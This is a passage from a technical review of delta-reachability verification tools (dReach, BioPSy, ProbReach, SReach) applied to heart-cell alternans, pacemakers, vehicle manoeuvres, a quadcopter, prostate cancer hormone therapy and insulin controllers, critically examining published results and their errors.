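| τin | 0.01 | 0.3 to 0.3729 | 0.3730 to 0.4 | 48.9 h |
| τout | 0.01 | 4.9995 to 6 | 3 to 4.9990 | 18.3 h |
| τclose | 0.01 | 131.8586 to 150 | 130 to 131.8584 | 23.6 h |
| τopen | 0.01 | 7.5 to 20 | none | 30.6 h |

With a tolerance of 0.01, alternans sets in when stimuli arrive less than about 332 milliseconds apart, which is faster than about 180 beats per minute. The upper end of the range searched for this spacing is unclear. The paper's text gives 330, two rows of its table give 350, and the third row gives a range from 332.4716 to 330. Since the threshold lies above 330, the search must have extended beyond the range given in the text.

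The definition of alternans affects these figures far more than delta does. Lowering the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the threshold by more than 20 milliseconds, while the widest uncertain region for the time between stimuli is 0.003 milliseconds. The observer also leaves out the part of each action potential that falls within the 1-millisecond stimulus, so the last decimal places describe the automaton more than the cell. It compares only the third and fourth beats, and in a cell that takes longer to settle, those might differ even though later beats are equal.

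Islam and colleagues compared the thresholds with simulations of the same model. The comparison is a useful check on the automaton, but it does not show that a real cell would change its behaviour at 332 milliseconds.

The search examines one parameter at a time, and the number of boxes could grow exponentially with the number of parameters. *Probabilistic reachability for multi-parameter bifurcation analysis of cardiac alternans* (Islam, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2019) therefore handles two and three parameters by reducing the automaton to five modes and using statistical estimates instead of proofs. It treats the parameters as random and labels a box as alternans if the estimated probability exceeds a limit such as 0.9. Short intervals between stimuli, low τin, high τout and high τclose favoured alternans, as in the earlier results.

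They also call τopen the most sensitive parameter and say this agrees with an experimental study in which the opening and closing of the gate played a critical role. But in their runs almost every value of τopen from 20 to 30 produced alternans, and in 2016 every value from 7.5 to 20 did. Since varying τopen this widely hardly changed the outcome, the parameter does not look sensitive, at least near these settings. The experiment supports the claim that the gate is important in general, but not where any threshold lies.

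### Adding a device to the heart

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock if it detects a dangerous rhythm. Islam and colleagues relate their 2019 study to choosing which patients receive one. Guidelines take account of alternans in the electrocardiogram, and experiments link it to alternans in cells. The study concerns a regularly stimulated cell and includes no implant.

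Verifying the device itself requires modeling it together with the heart, because each affects the other. A poster, *Closed Loop Formal Verification of ICDs using Cardiac Electrophysiological Models*, outlines such a framework for defibrillators. The device has to distinguish fast rhythms that start in the ventricles from those that start above them, and the poster lists signal features the device can use, including the heart rate, the stability of the intervals and the suddenness of onset. It also describes a hierarchy of heart models and RADIANT, a software package that simulates heart tissue on graphics processors, though a proof would need more than simulation.

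A simple pacemaker shows how to model such a loop in dReach. Suppose the device delivers a pulse whenever 1,000 milliseconds have passed since the last beat or pulse, and the heart must never pause for more than 1,010 milliseconds. The model needs two clocks. The device's clock restarts after every pulse, even if the cell didn't respond, while the observer's clock restarts only when the cell fires. The unsafe set contains all states where the observer's clock exceeds 1,010 milliseconds.

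The results on stimulus strength for the BCF model also apply to this loop. If the pulse has a strength of 0.25 or less, a cell at rest will not fire, and the pacemaker fails unless the heart beats on its own. For pulses between 0.9 and 1.1, the "delta-sat" answer is not enough, because a pacemaker has to work with every pulse it may deliver. The analyst would have to ask instead whether a cell can receive such a pulse and not fire, and an "unsat" answer would rule that out.

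The main obstacle is depth, the number of jumps in a run. The 2019 alternans automaton makes four jumps per beat, so one minute at 60 beats per minute takes 240 jumps. The largest heart-cell formula in the 2013 tests had 55 jumps and took more than five hours. An analyst can sometimes avoid long runs by finding a set of states to which the loop always returns. If every trajectory that starts in this set meets the requirement for one beat and ends in the set again, the same holds for every later beat, so dReach only has to check one beat.

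Single-cell models also leave out the spread of the signal through tissue. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2014) studied a one-dimensional cable of cells, which is closer to a real heart, with a different method that encloses all trajectories from a set of starting states in a tube. According to Islam and colleagues, Huang's group examined two stimulation rates and judged by eye that only one produced alternans, without formally defining or verifying the property. The property in the single-cell study is more precise.

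### Parking a car

Kong lists powertrain control at Toyota and autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon among the applications of dReach, but gives no results for them. He describes in more detail the problem of parking a car by sliding it into the space. The automaton's four modes are speeding up, turning, drifting and parked. Each of the three moving modes has its own differential equations for variables that include the car's position, speed and angle. The unknowns are the times at which to switch modes. The goal is to reach the parked mode, so a witness amounts to a plan for the manoeuvre.

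Such a plan guarantees less than a proof of safety does, as a simpler manoeuvre shows. A car accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² for t seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² until it stops. It covers t² metres while accelerating and t²/2 while braking. It stops in a bay that extends from 6.0 to 6.5 metres ahead only if t is between 2.00 and about 2.08 seconds. If dReach checks whether the car can stop in the bay, it might return a witness with t = 2.04, which stops the car at 6.24 metres.

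If the road is damp and the car brakes at only 3.5 m/s², the same plan stops it at 6.54 metres, past the end of the bay. The witness did not cover this case, because the model had only one braking rate. Replacing this rate with a range would not help if the solver could still choose a favourable value from it. The analyst needs a second query that fixes t at 2.04, lets the braking rate vary from 3.5 to 4.5 m/s² and checks whether the car can stop outside the bay. For this plan the answer is "delta-unsafe". A shorter acceleration would not fix the plan, because at 4.5 m/s² the car already stops at 6.01 metres, only a centimetre past the start of the bay.

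The first query searches for a plan, and the second tests it against everything the driver cannot control. A steering or braking system that reacts to the car's position would let the plan adjust, but the model would then have to include the controller, as it does in the pacemaker loop.

### The quadcopter

Gao and colleagues included a quadcopter in their 2014 experiments to show that dReach can handle the full motion of a flying vehicle. They list twelve differential equations: three for the rates of rotation, three for the angles φ, θ and ψ, three for the velocity and three for the position. The equations use the squares of the four rotor speeds, and differences between them turn the vehicle. The formulas contain 17 equations per mode, so the paper omits five, perhaps for the rotor speeds and a clock.

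With δ = 0.01, the results were:

| Modes | Jumps | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | delta-sat | 2.4 s |
| 2 | 2 | delta-sat | 5.0 s |
| 4 | 3 | delta-sat | 13.8 s |
| 4 | 3 | unsat | 2.8 s |

These times are short for a model of this size, but it is hard to judge what they show about flight because Gao and colleagues do not state the goals or the time limits with the results. A very short flight would be much easier to enclose than a long one. They say they used the model to solve control problems, which suggests that the goals were destinations.

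The printed equations also need correction before reuse. In the equation for vertical speed, gravity and rotor thrust have the same sign, so with a positive g the rotors push the vehicle down. The terms that couple the three rotation rates have the opposite sign from Euler's equations for a rigid body, which matters when the vehicle turns about two axes at once.

The equations for the angles are correct where they can be compared with the standard form, but they are needlessly complicated. A recurring denominator, sin²φ cos θ/cos φ + cos φ cos θ, simplifies to cos θ/cos φ. The shorter form would give the solver tighter enclosures because it repeats fewer variables. It also makes it easier to see that the equations divide by zero when θ reaches 90 degrees. They are no longer Lipschitz-continuous there, so the decidability theorem does not apply. The domain of θ has to exclude this angle, so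 any "safe" answer covers only flights that stay away from it.

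## Finding parameters for biological and therapy models

The heart-cell studies used reachability to separate parameter values that allow a cell to fire from those that don't. The same method can fit a model to measurements or choose treatment settings. In this procedure, called parameter synthesis, the analyst leaves the unknown constants open, writes the required behaviour as the goal, and reads values for the constants from the witness.

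### From measurements to a formula

Suppose a substance decays according to dx/dt = −px from a known start of x = 10, and the rate p is unknown. Measurements give x = 6 at time 1 and x = 3.7 at time 2. In their 2013 paper on differential equations, Gao and colleagues gave a general formula for such problems:

∃p ∈ P ∃x₀ ∈ X: φ(x₀) ∧ a₁ = y(p, t₁, x₀) ∧ … ∧ aₖ = y(p, tₖ, x₀)

Here p stands for all the unknown parameters, x₀ for the initial state and φ for any conditions on it. The function y gives the solution of the differential equations at a given time, and aᵢ is the value measured at time tᵢ. The sets P and X must be bounded.

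Noisy data can make this formula unsatisfiable because its equations require the model to match every measurement exactly. In the example, the first measurement requires p = 0.511 and the second p = 0.497, so no value satisfies both, and "unsat" is a correct answer even if the substance does decay as the model describes. The analyst should replace each equation with a band, |y(p, tᵢ, x₀) − aᵢ| ≤ ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is the measurement error. Using a large delta instead does not reliably solve the problem, because the solver may still answer "unsat" whenever the original formula is false.

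With allowed errors of 0.5 at time 1 and 0.4 at time 2, the solution must lie between 5.5 and 6.5 at time 1 and between 3.3 and 4.1 at time 2. Values of p from about 0.446 to 0.554 meet both conditions.

For hybrid models, Liu and colleagues ask whether some combination of parameter values lets the model reach the goal in k jumps. To include measurements, the analyst can add a clock and a jump at each measurement time, with a guard that requires the state to lie in the band. Each measurement then uses one of the k jumps.

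### Accepted, rejected and undecided boxes

An "unsat" answer for a box of parameter values rules out every value in it. A "delta-sat" answer gives a candidate that may fit only the weakened model, and it leaves the other values in the box undecided.

To show that every value in a box works, the analyst has to negate the question and ask whether any value makes the solution miss at least one band. If the answer is "unsat", the whole box fits the data. The search for alternans combined two opposite questions in this way, and the same procedure works for the decay model. Start with p between 0 and 1.6, halve every box that neither question settles, and stop at a width of 0.025. With δ = 0.001, the search examines 17 boxes and ends with this partition:

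| Values of p | Can a value fit both bands? | Can a value miss a band? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.425 | unsat | not needed | rejected |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | delta-sat | delta-sat | undecided |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | delta-sat | unsat | accepted |
| 0.55 to 0.575 | delta-sat | delta-sat | undecided |
| 0.575 to 1.6 | unsat | not needed | rejected |

The undecided boxes contain the two ends of the true range, and halving the minimum width would halve them.

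If both questions return "unsat" for the same box, the model is faulty. Any solution that lasts until the second measurement either fits the data or misses a band, so two "unsat" answers mean that no solution lasts that long. Too narrow a domain could cause this.

The negated question is easy to get wrong in hybrid models. If the goal is that a tumour marker exceeds 30 at some time, its negation is that the marker never exceeds 30, not that it is below 30 at some time. An observer like the one for alternans avoids this confusion if it gives its result at a fixed time.

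### A model of intermittent hormone therapy

Androgens such as testosterone stimulate the growth of prostate cancer, so doctors treat advanced cases by suppressing these hormones. Continuous suppression has serious side effects, and most patients relapse after 18 to 24 months because some cancer cells grow without androgens. Intermittent therapy pauses treatment when the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a tumour marker, falls to a threshold r₀ and resumes it when the level rises to r₁. In clinical trials, intermittent therapy cost less than continuous suppression and gave patients a better quality of life, but its effect on relapse depended on the patient and the schedule.

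To look for suitable thresholds, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Personalized Cancer Therapy Using Delta-Reachability Analysis*, built a hybrid automaton with one mode for treatment and one for pauses. Its main variables are the hormone-sensitive cells x, the resistant cells y and the androgen level z:

- dx/dt = (αx·S₁(z) − βx·S₂(z) − m₁(1 − z/z₀) − λx)x + μx
- dy/dt = m₁(1 − z/z₀)x + (αy(1 − dz/z₀) − βy)y
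- dz/dt = −z/τ + μz during treatment, and (z₀ − z)/τ + μz during pauses

The α terms describe cell division and the β terms cell death. Sensitive cells turn into resistant ones at a rate of up to m₁, and z₀ is the normal androgen level. PSA is a weighted sum of x and y, but the jump conditions use x + y. Treatment pauses when x + y is at most r₀ and falling, or after a maximum treatment time. It resumes when x + y is at least r₁ and rising.

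S₁ and S₂ are sigmoids. In the published equations, both rise with the androgen level, which would mean that suppressing the hormone protects sensitive cells from dying. S₂ should fall instead, as the accompanying text explains. With the published constants, PSA takes about 30 days to halve under treatment if the sign is corrected, and 90 days or more if it is not. dReach found that the model can halve PSA within 60 days, so the model file probably had the right sign.

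The constant d determines how resistant cells respond to androgen, which nobody has been able to measure directly in patients. Liu and colleagues compared three hypotheses. Under H1 (d = 0), androgen has no effect on these cells. Under H2 (d = 1 − βy/αy), they stop multiplying at the normal androgen level. Under H3 (d = 1), they decline at that level. The unknowns were the thresholds, with r₀ between 0 and 7.99 and r₁ between 8 and 15 ng/ml. A run counted as free of relapse if PSA stayed at or below 30 and y at or below 1 for 365 days. A second test compared the sigmoids with the flatter curves of an earlier model by Ideta and co-workers. With δ = 0.001, the answers were:

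| Question | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Can a schedule prevent relapse for a year under H1? | unsat | 3.94 s |
| Under H2? | unsat | 5.26 s |
| Under H3? | delta-sat | 472 s |
| Can PSA halve within 60 days with sigmoids? | delta-sat | 10.1 s |
| With Ideta's curves? | unsat | 0.5 s |

Liu and colleagues concluded that only H3 matches the record of Patient 1, who avoided relapse for years. They also concluded that sigmoids describe the sensitive cells better than Ideta's curves do.

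Both conclusions are stronger than the "unsat" answers support. The first three runs left only the thresholds open and kept the growth rates fitted to Patient 1. Under H1, resistant cells grow at a rate of αy − βy = 0.0074 per day whatever the schedule, which multiplies them by 15 in a year, so any initial y above 0.067 exceeds the limit. If αy − βy were 0.002, the cells would only double. The run therefore excludes H1 only in combination with these rates. Excluding H1 itself would require leaving the rates open within the range that the patient's data permit. The test of Ideta's curves also left only the initial number of sensitive cells open, so other constants in the same curves might pass.

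Pauses in treatment help under H3 because resistant cells grow by about 0.7 per cent a day during treatment but shrink by about 1.7 per cent a day at normal androgen levels. Their number therefore does not increase overall if the androgen level is normal for roughly 30 per cent of the time.

### Schedules for individual patients

Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to the PSA records of patients in a phase II trial and used dReach to look for a schedule that would prevent relapse for the following year. They fitted the constants with an evolutionary search, a method that repeatedly varies and selects candidate values, so the fits carry no guarantee. dReach searched only for the two thresholds:

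| Patient | Pause at r₀ (ng/ml) | Resume at r₁ (ng/ml) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 10.8 | 526 s |
| 11 | none found | none found | 0.3 s |
| 15 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 28 s |
| 26 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 203 s |

The times are based on the assumption that the runs follow the order of the patients. The paper's text matches the runs to patients differently and links Patient 11 to a run that returned "delta-sat", although it also reports "unsat" for this patient. The preprint, *Towards Personalized Prostate Cancer Therapy Using Delta-Reachability Analysis* (2014), contains the same contradiction.

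For Patient 11, Liu and colleagues suggest that the number of resistant cells may already have been high. If y exceeded 1 at the start, the patient would count as relapsed before the schedule began, whatever the threshold. That would explain why the refutation took 0.3 seconds, but it would also make the result vacuous. The result also covers only schedules within the limit on jumps.

For the other three patients, the thresholds come from witnesses. A delta of 0.001 is small compared with the limits of 30 and 1, so it is unlikely to be the main source of error. A greater concern is that dReach does not look for the best schedule or check whether nearby thresholds also work.

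Simulations in the same study suggest that small differences can matter. For an invented Patient C, pausing at 4 and resuming at 10 did not prevent relapse, but resuming at 10.6 avoided or delayed it. (The death rate of resistant cells printed for this patient, 0.189 per day, is probably a misprint for 0.0189. It exceeds their division rate of 0.0426 so far that they would die out under any schedule.)

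The automaton also switches at the exact moment PSA crosses a threshold, whereas a clinic tests PSA only occasionally. With Patient 1's constants and the corrected sign, a PSA just below 10.8 during a pause would rise to about 15 within 30 days. If tests are a month apart, treatment could resume at any level in between. A better model would allow jumps only at test times and give the test result an error band.

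As with the parking plan, a second query should fix the schedule, let the patient's growth rates vary within plausible ranges, and check whether relapse can occur.

### BioPSy

The therapy study used witnesses to find individual values. *BioPSy* (Madsen, Shmarov and Zuliani, 2015) presents a tool that sorts whole boxes of parameter values into accepted, rejected and undecided. The tool reads a series of measurements and a model in SBML, a standard format for biological models. The user chooses which parameters to leave open and sets the noise η allowed in the data, the smallest box size ε, and the solver's delta.

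BioPSy takes the measurements in order and builds a formula for each one. The formula follows the solution from the initial time and requires it to lie in the band at the time of the measurement. dReal tests each box, and BioPSy splits undecided boxes until each piece is accepted, rejected or too small to split. Accepted boxes go on to the next measurement. Each formula therefore contains one stretch of flow and one band, however many measurements there are.

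Madsen and colleagues illustrate the task with dx/dt = kt and the measurements 0, 1, 4 and 9 at times 0 to 3, each uncertain by 0.1. If x starts at exactly 0, then x = kt²/2, and the last measurement restricts k most, to the interval from 1.978 to 2.022. If the starting value is also uncertain by 0.1, any k from 1.956 to 2.044 fits the data for some starting value, but only k = 2 fits for all of them. With the starting value left open, the negated question can confirm only values of k that fit for all starting values, so every box within the wider interval would stay undecided, however small ε is. To avoid this, the analyst can treat the starting value as another parameter and split its range too.

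The tool's three case studies each left two parameters open:

| Model | Data | Parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer therapy | Five treatment periods of one patient, 4 to 5 points each | αy and βx, both from 0 to 0.05 | 12 h |
| Cell cycle | 10 simulated points | Two reaction rates | 10 min |
| Human starvation | 25 simulated points | Two constants | 5 min |

For the cancer patient, BioPSy accepted values of αy between about 0.021 and 0.025 and of βx between about 0.0325 and 0.0332. This region covers less than a thousandth of the area searched. In the cell-cycle model, BioPSy accepted every value of one rate from 175 to 185, so the data do not narrow down that rate within this range.

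In 2015, BioPSy accepted only models without jumps, so it treated each treatment period separately. Madsen and colleagues planned an extension to hybrid models, and Shmarov (2016) described one in slides on parametric hybrid systems. He notes that an undecided box may be a false alarm caused by a large delta. *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014) also uses the therapy model, but with random parameters, which the next section covers.

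### Fitting the data and being right

BioPSy can also check parameter estimates from other programs. Madsen and colleagues used seven optimisation methods to estimate four rates of the cancer model and checked each result against the five treatment periods. Three estimates failed in every period, and only one passed in all five. That estimate gives both types of cell a negative division rate and resistant cells a negative death rate, which is biologically impossible. The guarantee is correct because the curve passes through every band, but it doesn't ensure that the parameters make biological sense, so the analyst has to restrict them to meaningful values beforehand.

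PSA data also provide little information about the resistant cells while these contribute only a small part of the total. In the therapy study, all four patients have the same division rate αy, and three have the same death rate βy, although relapse in the model depends on the difference between these rates. This suggests that the data did not determine the rates well for each patient. Because the two rates are close, errors in them have a large effect. With Patient 1's values, raising αy by 5 per cent makes the resistant cells grow about 16 per cent faster when there is no androgen.

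Letting more parameters vary would represent this uncertainty better, but the number of boxes grows quickly. If each parameter's range is 50 of the smallest boxes wide, two parameters give 2,500 boxes, four give 6.25 million and six give about 16 billion. The search can accept or reject large boxes without splitting them, so it needs the smallest ones mainly along the boundary of the accepted region, but the number of boxes along that boundary also grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

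Liu (2020), in *A Model Checking-based Analysis Framework for Systems Biology Models*, combined these steps into one procedure. BioPSy estimates parameters for models with a single mode, and dReach does so for models with several. If the answer is "unsat", the analyst revises the model using statistical methods. If the model matches both the data used for fitting and separate test data, the analyst then studies its stability or looks for therapies. Testing on separate data helps to detect a model that merely reproduces the measurements used to fit it. Liu's example of a rejected model is the Fenton-Karma heart cell model, though its refutation may be vacuous.

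Liu calls the cancer and heart studies proofs of concept. The therapy paper compares the fitted curves with past records, but no patient followed the schedules it proposes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that testing these schedules might take years of clinical studies.

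## Computing probabilities when parameters are random

Sorting parameter values into accepted and rejected boxes shows which values lead to a goal, but not how likely the system is to reach it. If the analyst knows how likely each value is, the same kind of search can give that probability. *ProbReach* (Shmarov and Zuliani, 2014) describes a tool that does this by calling dReach.

The random quantities in a ProbReach model are initial values or parameters. They are drawn at the start and stay fixed, and the rest of the model is deterministic, so each value r leads to a single trajectory. The user chooses a number of jumps k and a width ε, and ProbReach computes an interval no wider than ε that is certain to contain the probability of reaching the unsafe set with k jumps. This probability is the integral of f(r)·I(r), where f is the probability density of r, and I(r) is 1 if the trajectory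 reaches the set and 0 otherwise. ProbReach does not handle models in which noise continuously disturbs the motion.

### Adding up the certain boxes

ProbReach starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, and divides the range of r into boxes. As in the search for alternans, it runs two opposite dReach queries on each box. If the first shows that no value in the box reaches the set, ProbReach subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. If the second shows that every value in the box reaches it, ProbReach adds the box's probability to the lower bound. It splits any box that neither query settles.

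Suppose x follows dx/dt = −x from a start distributed uniformly between 2 and 4, and the goal is x ≥ 1 at time 1. Halving the undecided box four times gives:

| Split | Newly settled box | Result | Still undecided | Probability interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [3, 4] | always reaches | [2, 3] | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | [2, 2.5] | never reaches | [2.5, 3] | [0.5, 0.75] |
| 3 | [2.75, 3] | always reaches | [2.5, 2.75] | [0.625, 0.75] |
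| 4 | [2.5, 2.625] | never reaches | [2.625, 2.75] | [0.625, 0.6875] |

The exact probability is (4 − e)/2, about 0.641, because x reaches the goal if it starts at e ≈ 2.718 or higher. The bounds change only after an "unsat" answer, so the interval always contains the true probability, and the user can stop the program at any time.

Delta determines how far the splitting can go. The sixth split produces the box [2.71875, 2.75], whose lowest trajectory ends at 1.00017. With δ = 0.001, dReach may report that a trajectory from this box can miss the goal, which would leave the box undecided. With δ = 0.00001, it must return "unsat". *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters*, which contains the theory behind the tool, therefore allows delta to shrink with the boxes.

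The theory paper claims that, with continuous random parameters, the user can always make the interval as narrow as they like. This also requires exact ties to have probability zero. Suppose x stays at 1 whatever the random parameter is, and the goal is x ≥ 1. The probability of reaching the goal is 1, but the weakened version of "x fails to reach 1" is true for every positive delta, so the interval may never narrow from [0, 1].

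*Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* gives a formula for the second query that has a more serious problem. The formula covers only trajectories that make all k jumps and omits those that run out of time earlier. In the example, suppose that x jumps to a second mode when it falls to 1, that it has one time unit to fall, and that the second mode is the goal. Only starts of at most e get there in time, so the probability is about 0.359. But no trajectory can enter the second mode without reaching the goal, so the query returns "unsat" for the whole range, and the algorithm reports a probability of 1. The tool paper defines the query correctly, as a search for any value that does not reach the set. An analyst who writes the model file has to make sure that trajectories with too few jumps count as failures.

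This query is easy to write incorrectly, as the sample file in the tool paper shows. The goal is a temperature between 19.9 and 20.1 at a fixed time, so the complement should be a temperature outside this range at the same time. The file joins the temperature and time conditions with "or" instead of "and", so even a trajectory that reaches the goal satisfies the complement, and the lower bound could never rise above zero.

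### Integrating the density

The probability of a box is simple to compute for a uniform distribution, but most densities need numerical integration. ProbReach uses Simpson's rule together with its error term. For a box from a to b with midpoint m and width w, the integral of f is

(w/6)·(f(a) + 4f(m) + f(b)) − (w⁵/2880)·f⁽⁴⁾(ξ)

for some unknown point ξ in the box. Replacing the fourth derivative at ξ with an interval that contains all its values on the box gives guaranteed bounds. For the standard normal density between 0 and 1, the fourth derivative lies between −0.484 and 1.197, so the integral lies between 0.34111 and 0.34170. Halving the box reduces the width of this result from about 0.0006 to 0.00002.

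Delta-reachability needs bounded ranges, but a normal distribution has no largest or smallest value, so ProbReach cuts off the tails. It reserves a fraction t of the permitted width ε for them and chooses a range that contains more than 1 − tε of the probability. With ε = 0.001 and t = 0.5, cutting at 3.5 standard deviations from the mean is enough, since only 0.00047 of the probability lies outside. ProbReach computes the upper bound as if every value in the tails reaches the set, and the lower bound as if none does. The 2014 paper misprints the condition as (1 − t)ε, which with these values would allow a range containing only 0.05 per cent of the probability. Shmarov and Zuliani (2015) give the correct version in *ProbReach*.

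With several independent random parameters, ProbReach divides the range of each one and examines every combination of the resulting intervals. Errors in the separate integrals compound, so each of n parameters needs a precision ε′ such that (1 + ε′)ⁿ − 1 is at most ε. For ten parameters and ε = 0.001, ε′ is about 0.0001. If a parameter takes only a few discrete values, ProbReach analyses each value and weights the result by that value's probability. If a model has only such parameters, ProbReach cannot guarantee the width of the probability interval, because it cannot split a single value that it fails to decide.

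### Benchmarks and the comparison with simulation

All the benchmarks of 2014 have one random quantity. The times below are for one processor core:

| Event | Random quantity | Jumps | Probability | Interval width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thrown ball travels a distance of 100 | Initial speed | 0 | 0.0000822 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 64 s |
| The same | Initial speed | 3 | 0.7388 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3,806 s |
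| A thermostat is near 20 degrees at time 0.6 | Initial temperature | 1 | 0.00668 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 71 s |
| A thermostat with delays is near 20 degrees at time 1.7 | Initial temperature | 6 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 268 s |
| Blood glucose returns to normal within an hour of starting insulin | Initial insulin effect | 1 | 0.9997 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,498,765 s |

A hand calculation confirms the result for the simpler thermostat. Its starting temperature must be between 27.06 and 27.61 degrees, which has a probability of 0.00668 when the mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 1. The ball's results do not match its description, which gives the speed a mean of 20 and a variance of 1. Under that distribution, the ball would almost never cover the distance without bouncing. All four published probabilities fit a standard deviation of 3, so the model file probably used that value.

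Intervals this narrow are practical to compute because a single threshold leaves only one undecided box after each round of splitting, so thirty rounds reduce the width by a factor of about a billion. With two random parameters, the boundary between success and failure is usually a curve, and the number of undecided boxes roughly doubles each round, so a width of 10⁻⁹ would take on the order of a billion boxes.

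Shmarov and Zuliani compared ProbReach with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values and counts how often the simulated system reaches the goal. For the thermostat with delays, 230 billion simulations took 33,015 seconds and gave an interval from 0 to 5.1 × 10⁻⁶. ProbReach took less than a hundredth of that time, and its interval was thousands of times narrower. Much of the difference in width comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound that they used to compute the simulation interval. That bound gives the same width however rare the event is. The estimate from these simulations has a standard error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a better interval would have been only several times wider than ProbReach's.

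For the glucose model, whether ProbReach is faster than Monte Carlo depends on how the Monte Carlo confidence interval is calculated. Shmarov and Zuliani calculate that Monte Carlo would need 1.38 billion samples to match a width of 10⁻⁴ with 99.9 per cent confidence. At about 0.6 seconds per sample, that would take about 26 years, against 40 days for ProbReach. However, failures are so rare in this model that an interval based on the observed variance would need only about 1.4 million samples, which would take less than ten days. ProbReach is slower than that, but it has the advantage that its answer is certain.

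### Unknown parameters without a distribution

A parameter is called nondeterministic when the analyst knows its range but not how likely its values are. Each value gives a different probability of reaching the goal, so the answer is a range of probabilities. In the example, suppose the decay rate p in dx/dt = −px can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The system reaches the goal for every p if it starts above 3.004, and for no p if it starts below 2.460. The probability therefore lies between 0.498 and 0.770, depending on p. More splitting cannot narrow this range, because the range comes from not knowing p.

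The extended version of ProbReach computes an interval that contains the whole range of possible probabilities. For a ball thrown at a random speed and angle from an unknown position between −5 and 5, the probability of passing 100 after one bounce lies between 0.0647 and 0.1294. The probability varies over this range because the starting position is unknown. A hand calculation with a standard deviation of 3 reproduces both ends.

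The interval can also be wider than the true range. If each value of the nondeterministic parameter makes a different half of the random values reach the goal, the probability is always 0.5, but there may be no random value that reaches the goal for every nondeterministic value. ProbReach can avoid this by splitting the nondeterministic range too and computing a separate interval for each piece.

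Nondeterminism greatly increases computing time. In the prostate cancer model, the division rate αy of the resistant cells was random, with a mean of 0.05. ProbReach took 737 seconds to bound the probability of relapse within 100 days between 0.4738 and 0.4744. Letting the division rate of the sensitive cells vary by less than 4 per cent widened the interval to between 0.4726 and 0.4743 and raised the time to 89,925 seconds.

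These figures hold only for the assumed distribution. The values of αy that BioPSy accepted for one patient were at most half the assumed mean. At those rates, the resistant cells would only slightly more than double in 100 days, whereas relapse in this model requires a tenfold increase. A guaranteed interval rules out numerical error, but it doesn't show whether the distribution suits the patient.

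*Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* also compares its results with simulations and claims that every Monte Carlo interval contains the corresponding ProbReach interval. The claim is false for a model in which one car overtakes another and then brakes to a stop. ProbReach computes a collision probability between 0.5064 and 0.5072, while the Monte Carlo interval ends at 0.5066. The intervals overlap, so the results are compatible.

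### Sampling with a solver

ProbReach has too many boxes to cover when a model has dozens of random parameters. *SReach* (Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2014) instead draws random values for all the parameters, runs dReach on the resulting automaton, and repeats until a statistical test has enough samples. The number of samples depends on the required precision and confidence, not on the number of parameters.

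SReach also allows jumps with random outcomes. For example, if a jump sets x to 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, SReach adds a random variable that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3, and uses its value to select the outcome. Because such variables have few possible values, SReach often samples the same combination again and can reuse the earlier answer. In one example with about 660 samples, this reduced the running time from 11,291 to 3,296 seconds.

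SReach counts every "delta-sat" answer as a success, including false alarms, so Wang and colleagues go too far in stating that the solver always decides correctly whether a sampled system reaches the unsafe set. In the decay example with δ = 0.01, the solver may accept any starting value above about 2.664, and the estimate could then settle near 0.668 instead of 0.641. More samples would not correct this error. However, the error can only raise the estimated probability of reaching the unsafe set, so a low estimate is still useful evidence of safety.

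A later method counts the samples that certainly reach the set and, separately, those that either reach it or remain undecided. If 640 of 1,000 samples certainly reach the set, 355 certainly do not and 5 remain undecided, the true proportion in the sample is between 0.640 and 0.645. Widening this range at both ends by the sampling error gives a confidence interval that also accounts for numerical error. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) describes these intervals as statistically and numerically rigorous.

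*An evaluation of estimation techniques for probabilistic reachability* (Vasileva and Zuliani, 2018) uses the two counts to compare ways of choosing samples and computing intervals. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace random points with a sequence that covers the range more evenly. With N samples, the error can shrink roughly as 1/N instead of 1/√N, but it is hard to bound in practice. Randomly shifting the whole sequence several times and comparing the results gives an estimate of the error.

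Safety analysis usually involves probabilities near 0 or 1, which need particular care. If none of 1,000 samples fails, the standard formula estimates a variance of zero and returns an interval of zero width, as if failure were impossible. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Vasileva and Zuliani include in their comparison, uses the exact binomial distribution and never has less than the stated confidence. For the same 1,000 samples, its upper limit on the failure probability is 0.37 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

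### Designing an insulin controller

An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and adjusts the dose from an insulin pump. Many such devices use a PID controller, whose output is a weighted sum of the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The weights are called gains. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues, 2017) treats the gains as nondeterministic parameters and the patient's meals as random ones. ProbReach then searches for the gains that make an unsafe glucose level least likely.

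The model covers a day with three meals of random size, averaging 40, 90 and 60 grams of carbohydrate, at random intervals. Glucose levels outside 4 to 16 mmol/L count as unsafe. A constant low dose of insulin fails with probability at least 0.973. The best controller found by the search fails with probability between 0.196 and 0.246, at 99 per cent confidence. Finding it took about 26 hours of computing time. The search uses random sampling, so it may have missed better controller gains.

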